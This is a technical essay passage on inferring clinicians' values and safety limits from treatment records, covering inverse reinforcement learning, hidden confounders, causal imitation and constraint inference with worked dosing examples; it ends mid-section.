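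In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the problem into two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding. The second is to learn how much weight each person gives each value, which they call the person's value system. They assume that everyone in the group shares roughly the same grounding, and suggest that this is plausible for some values in medicine.

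The first task uses comparisons. Experts look at two courses of action and rate how much better one serves a given value, such as sustainability. The algorithm then fits a reward for that value so that the difference in total reward between the two matches the rating. Demonstrations would be less informative here because if someone always picks the first of three options, their choices don't show how they would rank the other two.

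The ratings must show how strong each preference is as well as the order, because people trade values against one another. The paper illustrates this with two routes, whose scores are negative because they are penalties.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability but still prefers the less efficient route, because the gain in sustainability is large enough to make up for the lost time. An analyst who knew only which route was better on each value could not have predicted this choice.

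Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the ratings are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the courses of action, the fitted totals differ from the true ones only by a constant. If the value is a weighted sum of p features, p + 1 well-chosen courses of action are enough in principle. Their tests used far more, with 7,000 to 10,000 computer-generated comparisons for each value. Human experts would have to supply these ratings, perhaps by scoring each course of action on a simple scale, and their ratings would not be exact.

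The second task uses demonstrations. The algorithm runs the standard loop of adjusting the weights until the policy behaves like the person. It uses a known model of the environment, so an offline analyst would have to estimate the dynamics first.

One test simulated firefighters who balance professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). The algorithm recovered the weights on these two values to within 0.002 of the true ones, but it worked from the simulated firefighters' exact policies, not from a sample of their decisions. Estimates from a few hundred real decisions would also have sampling error.

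The other test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and drivers who gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The recovered weights reproduced every driver's route choices exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong.

| Value | True weight for one driver | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.45 |

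This driver doesn't care about sustainability and cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort, but the recovered weights suggest some concern for sustainability and nearly equal concern for efficiency and comfort. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The recovered weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between new, randomly chosen pairs of routes, so this test didn't reveal the error.

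A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), combines this separation with clustering. Its method learns one shared meaning for each value, and a set of weights and a policy for each group of people. It relies on people comparing two courses of action, saying which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm collects new comparisons as it learns, so it can't run on a fixed log of decisions.

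The follow-up also defines two measures that would help an analyst choose the number of groups. *Representativeness* is the share of comparisons on which a person's group ranks the options as that person does, averaged over everyone. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. If every clinician in a hospital had their own group, representativeness could be perfect, but conciseness would be close to zero if any two clinicians had nearly the same priorities. If A and B were put in a single group, the analyst would lose the difference between them that the board wanted to know about.

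### Whose priorities the records show

Even perfectly estimated weights would describe how a clinician decides under a particular hospital's rules. Suppose a clinician has A's weights, but every treatment requires a form whose burden equals one unit of harm. The log-odds of treatment fall from 2 to 1 in the first group and from 0 to −1 in the second, so the clinician treats 73% of the first group and 27% of the second. An analyst who doesn't know about the form will report a weight of 1 for benefit and 2 for harm, which is double the clinician's actual weight for harm.

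Patients' decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose one patient in five refuses the drug, whatever its benefit, and the log records refusals as waiting. A clinician with A's weights would then appear to treat 70% of the first group and 40% of the second. The fitted weights would mix the clinician's priorities with the patients' and describe neither accurately. They would suggest that the clinician wants 1.6 units of benefit for each unit of harm, when the true figure is 1.

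If patients simply accept what the doctor recommends, the log may not show what they wanted. One patient might accept severe side effects for a small chance of living longer, and another might not. If a clinician treats both the same way, no analysis of those decisions can reveal the difference. A policy trained on the inferred reward would then weigh side effects against longer life as the clinician did, for both patients. Asking patients to choose between descriptions of two courses of treatment could help, and an analyst can do this without giving them either. But the patients would be answering about an imagined illness, and they might choose differently when they are actually ill.

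The student records are different because the person who made each decision also experienced its result. A student's choice of a worked example to save time was evidence of that student's own priorities, although it could also reflect a mistake about what would help. The classroom policy Islam trained on such records could still overrule a student's choice, but did so less than half as often as the policy trained by reinforcement learning. The better test scores of students taught under Islam's policy don't show that a student who wanted to finish early was able to.

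## Trade-offs and information missing from the records

We could calculate clinician A's weights in the earlier example because A saw two groups of patients with different expected benefits. Suppose instead that every patient has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1. A treatment rate of 88% then gives only one equation, 3w_b − w_h = 2, for two unknown weights. All the pairs of weights below fit this equation, but they give very different predictions for a patient with the same benefit and twice the harm.

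| Weight on benefit | Weight on harm | Benefit wanted per unit of harm | Treated now | Treated if harm is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The difficulty here is that the log has no patients for whom the trade-off is different, even though it includes both treating and waiting. More patients of the same kind won't help.

Differences between patients don't always help. If a double dose has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 2, the second equation is just the first one doubled. Small differences help only a little. With 1,000 patients at a harm of 1 and another 1,000 at a harm of 1.1, all with a benefit of 3, the 95% margin of error on the weight for harm is about ±2.7. If the second group's harm is 2, the margin falls to about ±0.24. Treatment protocols make this problem worse because a rule that reserves a drug for one type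 of patient removes the borderline cases that would reveal the trade-off.

### Aims that the log leaves out

Few hospital logs include the price of a drug or the clinician's fear of a lawsuit. If such an aim affects decisions, the fitted reward will attribute its influence to whichever recorded outcome is correlated with it. Suppose A also cares about cost, with a weight of 1, and that a drug's cost rises by half a unit for each unit of harm. The analyst will report a weight of 1.5 on harm instead of 1. If the price then falls to zero, A will treat 73% of patients with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2, but the fitted weights will still predict 50%. Similarly, if A feared lawsuits more when an untreated patient had more to gain, the fitted weight on benefit would be too high.

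An aim that affects every patient equally is easier to handle. The treatment form in the last section doubled the apparent weight on harm because both groups of patients had the same harm. With a third group, whose benefit is 3 and harm is 2, the analyst can add a constant to the formula. From the three treatment rates of 73%, 27% and 50%, the analyst then recovers the correct weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1. The negative constant means that something discourages treatment, but it could be the form, a shortage of nurses or a dislike of prescribing.

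Refusals show up differently in the log, as a limit on the treatment rate. If one patient in five refuses the drug, the rate can't exceed 80%, however large the benefit. An analyst could notice this limit only if the log includes patients whom the clinician would almost always want to treat.

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, describe how an analyst can make this kind of mistake about which actions were possible, what the person knew or what they were planning. For example, if a drug is out of stock half the time and a clinician gives it to 88% of patients when it is available, the overall treatment rate is 44%. An analyst who doesn't know about the shortages will conclude that the clinician slightly prefers waiting. Steinhardt and Evans warn that such errors are easy to make when an algorithm is trained only to predict the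 recorded actions, because a false account of someone's values can predict those actions well.

### Signs that only the clinician saw

Suppose half of all patients have a sign, such as a grey complexion, that the clinician can see but nobody charts. The clinician treats 88% of patients who have it and 12% of the rest. The treatment rate in the log is 50%, so the analyst infers a value gap of 0, as if the clinician didn't care which action to take. The gap is actually 2 for patients with the sign and −2 for the rest. If the hospital later admits sicker patients, 80% of whom have the sign, the clinician will treat 73% of them.

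A hidden sign can also distort the trade-off between recorded outcomes. Suppose a clinician has A's weights of 1 and 1, but adds 2 to the value of treatment when the sign is present and subtracts 2 when it is absent. If the sign is equally common in both of A's original groups, the clinician looks more erratic than they are, but the ratio of the fitted weights is still correct. If 80% of the high-benefit patients have the sign and 20% of the others do, the fitted weights are about 1.5 on benefit and 2.5 on harm. The clinician then appears to require 1.65 units of benefit to accept each unit of harm, when the true figure is 1.

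*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert can see from those that the expert can't. The grey complexion is an example of the first kind, which the thesis calls privileged information. A factor that the expert can't see acts as noise in the demonstrations. For instance, faulty ward equipment might distort both the charted blood pressure and the charted dose, making them move together for reasons unrelated to any decision.

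Analysts can sometimes deal with this kind of noise with an *instrument*, a recorded influence on the state that has no connection to the hidden factor. They then measure how the expert responds to the changes in the state that the instrument causes. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for finding a valid instrument and two ways to learn a policy with it, one of which is offline.

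### Measuring how much is missing

If clinicians respond differently to patients who look identical in the log, either the clinicians are inconsistent or the log lacks something they knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and nobody records it, a standard method may make B look better and the doctors look wrong 25% of the time. The Harvard researchers instead trust the doctors and ask how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal.

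They split each state into a recorded and an unrecorded part. For each patient's stay, a set of numbers stands in for everything unrecorded, and these numbers adjust the reward for that stay alone. The method, MP-IRL (minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning), has two phases:

1. Fit one reward to everyone's decisions using only the recorded information, under the soft choice model.
2. Freeze that reward and find small adjustments for each stay that explain the remaining decisions. A penalty on the size of the adjustments keeps most of them near zero.

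Each adjustment raises or lowers the reward of one action for patients whose recorded measurements are close to a particular set of values. The method fixes the form of these adjustments because their size would otherwise be meaningless. For example, if the reward contained a free weight multiplied by a hidden factor, the analyst could halve the factor and double the weight without changing any decision. To measure how much information may be missing, the method totals the size of the adjustments in each stay and averages across stays.

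Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that moved to a central area and then turned left or right according to a hidden instruction. Standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9% of the actions in the central area correctly, and MP-IRL matched 99.6%. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size. In a version with two turns, the size was 1.1 when one hidden instruction controlled both and 2.7 when each had its own. The size therefore reflected how much information was hidden, not how many decisions that information affected.

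The next two tests used a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour and real records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The researchers hid some variables from the method and compared the results.

| Data | Variables the method could use | Actions matched, standard method | Actions matched, MP-IRL | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | All but one tissue measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
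| Tumour | Two tissue measurements and time | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Tumour | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as the researchers hid useful variables, and adding weak predictors to the intensive care data hardly changed them. This is good evidence that the measure responds to relevant information. But the measure has no absolute standard, so nobody can say whether 5.63 is acceptable for a hospital audit.

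The 89% match in the intensive care test is not a forecast of what clinicians would do with a new patient, because the method fits its adjustments to the same decisions it then matches. This makes the improvement in matching less impressive. The method had 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, while a stay has about 59 recorded steps on average. The penalty stops the method from simply memorising the decisions, but it does not remove this overlap.

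MP-IRL also can't distinguish missing information from carelessness. It would need much the same adjustments to fit a clinician who tossed a coin for each patient as to fit the clinician who noticed the grey complexion. Because the second phase freezes the shared reward, any distortion that the hidden sign caused in the first phase remains. A board could use the method to find where the log seems inadequate, but would need another way to find the correct weights.

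### When copying still works

An analyst can sometimes copy an expert successfully even when the expert knew more than the records show. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) starts with an example where copying fails. Drones film cars on a motorway and record their positions and speeds, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the drivers use. In a simple numerical version, the driver always makes the right choice and earns a reward of 1. A policy that copies how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation earns only 0.5, because it takes those actions at the wrong times.

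The same thing happens with the clinician who sees the uncharted sign. If waiting is scored as 0, the clinician's decisions are worth 0.76 per patient on average. A clone treats half the patients regardless of the sign, and its decisions are worth 0 on average.

Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for when knowing what causes what is enough to guarantee that a copy does as well as the expert:

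1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, including causes that nobody recorded.
2. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action, so that any remaining connection between action and reward comes from something other than the action's own effects.
3. Look for a set of recorded variables, available before the decision, that blocks every remaining connection.

If such a set exists, a policy that chooses each action as often as the expert does, given those variables, gets the same distribution of rewards as the expert. If none exists, the diagram alone isn't enough to guarantee that copying the expert will succeed.

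For example, suppose a clinician hears crackling in a patient's lungs that nobody charts, and the crackling matters to the patient's prospects only through the oxygen level, which is charted. The analyst can then copy how often the clinician treats at each oxygen level. Copying also works if the hidden factor affects the clinician's choice but not the patient, as a reminder poster in one consulting room might. It can fail if the clinician learns something about the patient from the crackling that the oxygen level doesn't show.

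Using more of the recorded variables can make an imitating policy worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated robot that crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The wind disturbs both the robot's movement and its compass, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. A policy that relies on the compass learns this correlation and steers into walls when the wind changes. The causal test excludes the compass. In the paper's experiments, methods that used every recorded variable almost never reached the goal.

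The motorway example involves a single decision, but *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient test for a series of decisions. Passing the test doesn't remove the ordinary difficulties of copying. In Tagor and colleagues' medium maze, where a successful run took about 300 steps, cloning with the right variables achieved 89% of the expert's success rate. This fell to 71% in a larger maze and 31% in a task that took more than 1,000 steps, because small errors carried the robot into situations that the expert's records didn't cover. Tagor and colleagues' new algorithms averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, but they learn partly from their own trial runs, so a hospital with only a fixed log couldn't use them as they stand.

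The analyst also has to supply the causal diagram, and omitting one arrow can invalidate the answer. But failing the test doesn't always rule out imitating the expert well. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that Zhang and colleagues' framework can use the frequencies in the data to succeed in particular cases where the general condition doesn't hold.

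None of this recovers the clinician's weights. Zhang and colleagues show that when the records omit the reward, the data can't determine how much reward a policy earns, even when a copy is sure to match the expert. Their results help a hospital that wants to reproduce good decisions, but an auditor who wants to know what the clinician was trading off needs other evidence.

### Records that end too early

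Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An analyst who concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. An analyst who understands the plan could be right every day, but a small error in the details might bring their accuracy below 99%. Selecting the most accurate model would then mean inferring the wrong values.

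If the log ends before day 100, it doesn't show even the one failed prediction. Suppose a treatment causes one unit of harm this week and its benefit arrives next month, after the patient has left the ward. The log then shows the clinician choosing a harm of 1 and a benefit of 0 in 88% of cases. The only weight on harm that fits is −2, so the clinician appears to want patients to suffer.

Delay can mislead in the other direction too. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work that she cares about, and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a standard model, which allows for random mistakes but not procrastination, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the work. When she does it, the model attributes her behaviour to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate. A model that allows for procrastination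 never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An analyst whose log stopped on day six could not tell which model was better.

Long-term plans are hardest to infer from brief records of many people. If one clinician is raising a dose while another is lowering one, they might have different priorities or be at different stages of the same plan. Records that follow one clinician or patient for longer help distinguish these explanations, but only if they cover the relevant events. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an online service might record years of a student's reading without recording the exam the student was preparing for.

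One objection is that a real plan leaves clues along the way. Someone studying for an exam reads different things from someone reading for pleasure, so the correct explanation should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but note that simple statistical models of word order long predicted text better than grammar-based models, even though the latter seemed closer to how language works. They suggest giving special attention to predictions closely tied to the reward. In the example of the boring task, that means checking what the person does on day 100 instead of averaging over all the days.

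### Reporting a range instead of a number

When several weights fit, the analyst can report all of them. If the clinician places some value on benefit and doesn't like harm, every pair of weights that fits the single equation at the start of this section implies that the clinician requires less than 3 units of benefit to accept each unit of harm. That range is wide, but it rules out a board's suspicion that the clinician refuses to accept any harm.

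The analyst can assume a limit on how much hidden information affects decisions and calculate the range of weights that limit allows. The table shows how much benefit clinicians A and B from the last section might want per unit of harm, given a limit on how far hidden factors shift the log-odds of treatment, up or down, in each group of patients.

| Largest hidden shift | Clinician A | Clinician B |
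|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 2.17 to 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 2.00 to 2.67 |

A shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of treatment by about 1.65. This makes the estimate of A's ratio almost useless, but B still gives harm more relative weight than A does, because the ranges for their ratios don't meet until the shift reaches 0.8. A comparison between clinicians can therefore be more reliable than an estimate of either one's ratio.

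Economists and statisticians have used sensitivity analyses like this for years. Benac and colleagues cite work by Altonji and others (2005) that uses the influence of recorded factors to judge how much unrecorded ones might matter. A hospital analyst could remove heart rate from the data, see how far the estimates move, and ask whether an unrecorded sign is likely to matter more than heart rate. This is a sensible guide, but the answer is still a judgement. Ranges can protect the board from false precision about hidden information, omitted aims or a lack of variety, but they don't show which value in the range is right.

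### Using outcomes to find mistakes

Most of these methods assume that the expert's decisions were good. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses what happened next to pick out decisions that were probably mistakes, following rules written with clinicians. One rule for sepsis counts how many of three measures got worse after a treatment: organ failure, lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and blood pressure. It flags the decision if the count is above the average for similar patients.

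The algorithm learns one policy from the flagged decisions and a better one mainly from the rest, then mixes the two to get a third of intermediate quality. It fits a reward that ranks the three policies in the expected order and trains a final policy on that reward. For sepsis, Perera and colleagues estimated a mortality rate of 11.87% under the final policy, compared with 14.76% for the best competing method and 21.36% for the clinicians. But these estimates come from old records, and the final policy's evaluation used the equivalent of only 860 of the 37,915 recorded decisions in the test data.

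Judging decisions by their outcomes is risky when clinicians know more than the log contains. Suppose patients with the uncharted sign get worse 80% of the time without treatment and 60% with it, while other patients get worse 20% of the time either way. Because the clinician mostly treats patients with the sign, 55% of treated patients get worse, compared with 27% of those who wait. All these patients look similar in the log, so a rule like the one for sepsis would flag treatment about twice as often as waiting, even though treatment doesn't raise the risk for either group. Perera and colleagues argue that their design reduces the bias from unrecorded factors, but they don't report a test of that claim.

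Outcome data seem more useful for dealing with short records. If the hospital can link its treatment log to later visits and deaths, the analyst can see the benefit the clinician was presumably aiming for, and the negative weight on harm may disappear. The linked records still wouldn't show whether a clinician who accepted a bad outcome made a mistake or preferred it to the alternatives.

### Learning a reward from clinical notes

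Doctors' notes contain some of what the charts leave out. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries of intensive care patients with sepsis and score each stay from 1 (a sudden death that might have been preventable) to 5 (a good recovery). The model also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Tan and colleagues then fitted a reward so that stays with higher scores received higher total rewards, giving more weight to informative summaries and larger differences in score.

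Three clinicians reviewed 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across 25,370 stays, the learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival-based reward. The correlations almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores between patients as a check.

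This approach helps when records end too early. The treatment data covered at most 72 hours for each patient, but the summary described the whole hospital stay, so the reward for an early decision could reflect a later recovery. Patients tended to recover faster when their clinicians had acted more like the trained policy. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, in data from a hospital in Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues caution that unrecorded factors could explain some of these associations.

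But the scores rate how the stay went, not what the clinician was trying to achieve. The researchers also settled some of the hardest trade-offs in advance through their instructions. For example, a patient who survives with a new and lasting need for dialysis always scores higher than one who dies after a long illness. Some patients and clinicians would disagree with that ranking, and the reward can't reflect their disagreement.

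Notes might be more useful to an auditor as a source of missing facts. A note written before the decision could mention the grey complexion, the family's objections or the lack of a bed, and the analyst could add these to the state. Discharge summaries are less suitable because their writers already know how the case ended. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work use notes from throughout the stay. Even those would leave out anything the clinician didn't think worth recording or didn't want to record, such as a fear of being sued.

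### Asking about the missing cases

An analyst can ask the clinician about a case that the log lacks. Suppose all the patients in the log have a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, as in the first example. The analyst could ask how much harm would make treatment and waiting equally attractive for a patient with the same benefit. If benefit and harm both have a weight of 1, the answer is 3. If benefit has a weight of 2 and harm a weight of 4, it is 1.5. A clinician who gives harm no weight would say that no amount is too much. Combined with the equation from the log, one answer determines both weights.

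That works only if the clinician's answer matches what they would do on the ward. The analyst can test this by also asking about cases the log covers. If the clinician claims to treat nearly all patients of a certain kind but treated only half of them in the log, either their other answers deserve less trust or the log is missing something about those patients.

Asking about hidden information is harder because the analyst doesn't know what to ask. MP-IRL could help choose cases to ask about. In the tumour simulator, when the method could use only the time of each decision, it placed large adjustments around months 3, 9 and 22, where the standard method made the most errors. An analyst who found such a pattern in real records could take a few of those cases to the clinicians and ask why they treated one patient and not another. If several clinicians mention the same uncharted sign, the hospital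 can start charting it, though it will still be missing from earlier records.

In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) review methods that learn from preferences. They observe that inverse reinforcement learning usually recovers a single objective, the provider's, and leaves out what patients say they want. They also describe two methods that ask patients. SAPP-Q-Learning uses each patient's preferences to trade quality of life against survival, and LUQ-Learning uses survey answers to infer how much patients care about several outcomes. Their own method combines the views of doctors and the community, but they have tested it only on simulated responses.

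These methods aim to recommend treatments that suit the patient, so they don't explain past decisions, but they could still help with an audit. If patients accept one unit of harm for one unit of benefit and their clinician wants 2.3 units of benefit for the same harm, the board has found a disagreement to discuss with both. If the patients' answers match the clinician's decisions, the clinician may have been following the patients' wishes, which the treatment log alone wouldn't show.

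## Inferring safety limits the expert never crosses

However heavily a clinician weighs harm, a reward made of weights implies that a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Some rules don't work that way. A clinician may refuse to exceed a maximum dose whatever the expected benefit. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to infer such limits from behaviour. It assumes that the expert earns as much reward as possible while keeping a separate quantity, the *cost*, within a limit:

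maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ ε

Costs can't be negative, so if ε is zero, the expert never does anything that carries a cost, and the constraint is called *hard*. If ε is above zero, the constraint is *soft*, and the expert may occasionally incur a high cost as long as the average stays within ε. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that methods for inferring constraints usually take the reward as known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same behaviour.

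### What a reward-seeker would have done

Scobee and Sastry published an early version of the method in 2020, for problems with a short list of states, and Malik and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states in 2021. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Calculate how someone who follows the known reward would behave without limits.
2. Compare this prediction with the expert's records.
3. Add a constraint against something that the prediction includes and the expert never did.
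4. Recalculate the behaviour under the new constraint, and repeat until it matches the records.

Suppose 200 patients had blood pressure so low that treatment could not wait, and the clinician gave them all the standard dose. The known reward, which counts only the effect on blood pressure, is 2 for a standard dose, 3 for a double dose and 4 for a triple dose. The table shows the soft choice model's predictions.

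| Round | Doses ruled out | Standard | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 2 | Triple | 27% | 73% | – |
| 3 | Triple and double | 100% | – | – |

Each round rules out the unused dose with the highest predicted probability, because this raises the likelihood of the records most. Ruling out the triple dose multiplies the probability of each recorded choice by 3, and then ruling out the double dose multiplies it by another 3.7.

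If the known reward made some other dose worth −5, the loop would not need to forbid it, because the reward already explains why the clinician never used it. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, see this as the main advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which they argue can't distinguish forbidden states from unrewarding ones. But the distinction depends on the known reward being accurate. If the clinician cares about side effects and the analyst's reward omits them, the loop will infer a ban on doses that the clinician avoids only because of their side effects.

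Many sets of constraints fit the same records. At one extreme, the analyst could forbid everything the expert never did. Most methods instead look for the smallest set that explains the behaviour, which can forbid too little. If breaking a real constraint would never increase the clinician's reward, the clinician would behave the same way without it, so the smallest set omits it. That constraint may still matter later under a different reward.

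### Running the loop on a fixed log

In the usual version, the learner practises in an environment that doesn't enforce the constraints. On a real ward, the policy from the first round would give 182 of the 200 patients more than the clinician ever gave. This training loop is worse than the ordinary online one because its early policies steer towards what the expert avoids.

An offline analyst has to predict those choices instead. A log of standard doses doesn't show what larger doses do, so the prediction requires medical knowledge or a second dataset.

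The usual protection against poor coverage can also keep the loop from inferring a limit. Suppose the analyst subtracts 10 from the value of every dose missing from the log. The first prediction then gives the standard dose to more than 99.9% of patients. Because this matches the records, the loop stops without inferring any limit. With a smaller penalty, it might infer one.

Hugessen and colleagues suggest adapting offline methods such as CLARE to infer constraints, but leave this to future work. Liu and colleagues' survey also lists a method by Quan and others (2024). Like Jarboui and Perchet's method, it reweights the visits in a log, so it can't add visits that the log doesn't contain.

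*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) addresses the problem in medicine and draws on earlier work on sepsis and mechanical ventilation. Any such method is hard to check on hospital records, because they seldom list the limits clinicians were observing. In a simulator, researchers can compare the inferred limits with the ones they set themselves.

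### Forbidden, disliked, unavailable or never considered

If none of 200 comparable patients received a double dose, we can be 95% confident that the clinician gives one to fewer than about 1.5% of such patients. The log-odds of a double dose against the standard one are therefore below about −4.2, with no lower limit. The known reward is 1 higher for the double dose than for the standard one, so the penalty that deters the clinician must be at least 5.2. It could be 6 or 60, or the double dose could be banned absolutely.

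These possibilities lead to nearly the same predictions for ordinary patients but different predictions for an emergency. Suppose the standard dose will almost certainly fail, so it is worth −10, while the double dose is still worth 3 before we subtract the penalty for whatever deters the clinician from using it.

| Why the log has no double doses | Use of the double dose in the emergency |
|---|---|
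| A dislike worth 6 | 99.9% |
| A dislike worth 13 | 50% |
| A dislike worth 20 | 0.1% |
| A rule against it | Never |
| The ward had too little of the drug | Never, until someone fetches more |
| The clinician never thought of it | Never, until a colleague suggests it |

If clinicians never gave a double dose because the ward was once short of stock, a policy that forbids it could let patients die. But a policy that infers only a mild dislike could kill patients if clinicians avoided the dose because it stops the heart. It seems best for an automated system to treat the dose as off limits and alert a clinician when the permitted options are failing, though this protects patients only if a clinician is available in time.

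More records of the same kind help only a little, because ten times as many patients lower the limit on the log-odds by just 2.3. To show that the deterrent counts for at least 13, the analyst would need nearly half a million ordinary patients, none of whom received a double dose. Twenty emergencies in which the clinician still didn't double the dose would show that it counts for at least 14.8, because the temptation was much greater. But the analyst still couldn't tell whether the clinician was following a rule or facing a shortage.

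*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for limits that hold across several tasks with different rewards. If an expert avoids the same action in every task, even when some of the rewards strongly favour it, a limit explains the avoidance better than a lack of interest does. Baert and colleagues note that this approach depends on varied demonstrations, which a hospital with one kind of patient may lack.

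An analyst can also look for policies that are surely allowed. Baert and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others (2024) that builds a safe set from the experts' feature totals. Suppose one clinician's patients receive 2 units of a drug and no fluids on average, and another's receive no drug and 4 units of fluids. If both clinicians respect the same limits on weighted sums of these averages, a policy that treats half the patients each way, averaging 1 unit of drug and 2 of fluids, must respect them too. This argument doesn't show that policies outside such mixtures are unsafe, and it covers only limits on averages, not rules such as a ban on giving both treatments to the same patient.

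### Whether limits need their own method

Most constraint methods solve three nested problems. The innermost finds a policy that earns as much as possible of

reward − λ × cost

The middle loop adjusts λ, the penalty per unit of cost, until the policy stays within the limit. The outermost loop revises the cost function to fit the expert's behaviour.

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the middle problem, which sets the weight on the cost, is unnecessary. A cost of 1 with a weight of 6 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1, so an algorithm that can learn costs of any size doesn't need a separate weight. The task then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and a learned penalty. Their proof requires that any positive multiple of an allowed cost function also be allowed. The method of Malik and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because its classifier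 can only output numbers between 0 and 1.

They tested the idea on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on where the robot could go. They measured the share of runs that broke a limit and the reward earned before the first violation. Even a basic version of the simpler method broke limits less often than Malik and colleagues' established implementation of the three-level method. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four summary statistics. Most of the improvement came from replacing a fixed cap on the costs with a penalty on any cost assigned to the expert's steps.

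Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods' margins of error overlapped on two of the five robots. The methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that the simpler method is always better. All the training took place online.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend the constraint methods in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but concede that the simpler approach needs less data. Their upper limit on the data required is larger for the three-level method by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. The three-level method uses the extra data to find where the known reward makes an unused action look better than the expert's, because those actions must carry a cost.

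They object that a penalty learned by the simpler method may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Suppose the method learns a penalty of 6 for the double dose. On another ward, fast recovery matters more, so the double dose is worth 10 and the standard dose is still worth 2. After the penalty, the double dose is worth 4, and a policy trained on that total gives it to 88% of patients. A hard constraint would still rule it out. Yue and colleagues prove that changes in the reward or the dynamics can cancel a learned penalty, whereas a transferred cost function keeps the policy safe in the critical regions that the two environments share. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that a reward can absorb safety implicitly, but that efficient transfer to new tasks requires building it in explicitly.

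Hugessen and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that an analyst can learn the penalty by the simpler method and then impose it on the new ward as a constraint, with a new weight. The danger therefore comes from reusing the old weight, whichever method was used to learn the penalty. Whether the double dose should have a weight at all cannot be settled from the 200 records. If the clinician merely disliked it, a policy that gives it to 88% of patients on the new ward might be right.

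### Limits that depend on the brakes

A hard constraint can also fail to transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference tends to recover every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. Engineers call this larger set the *backward reachable tube*.

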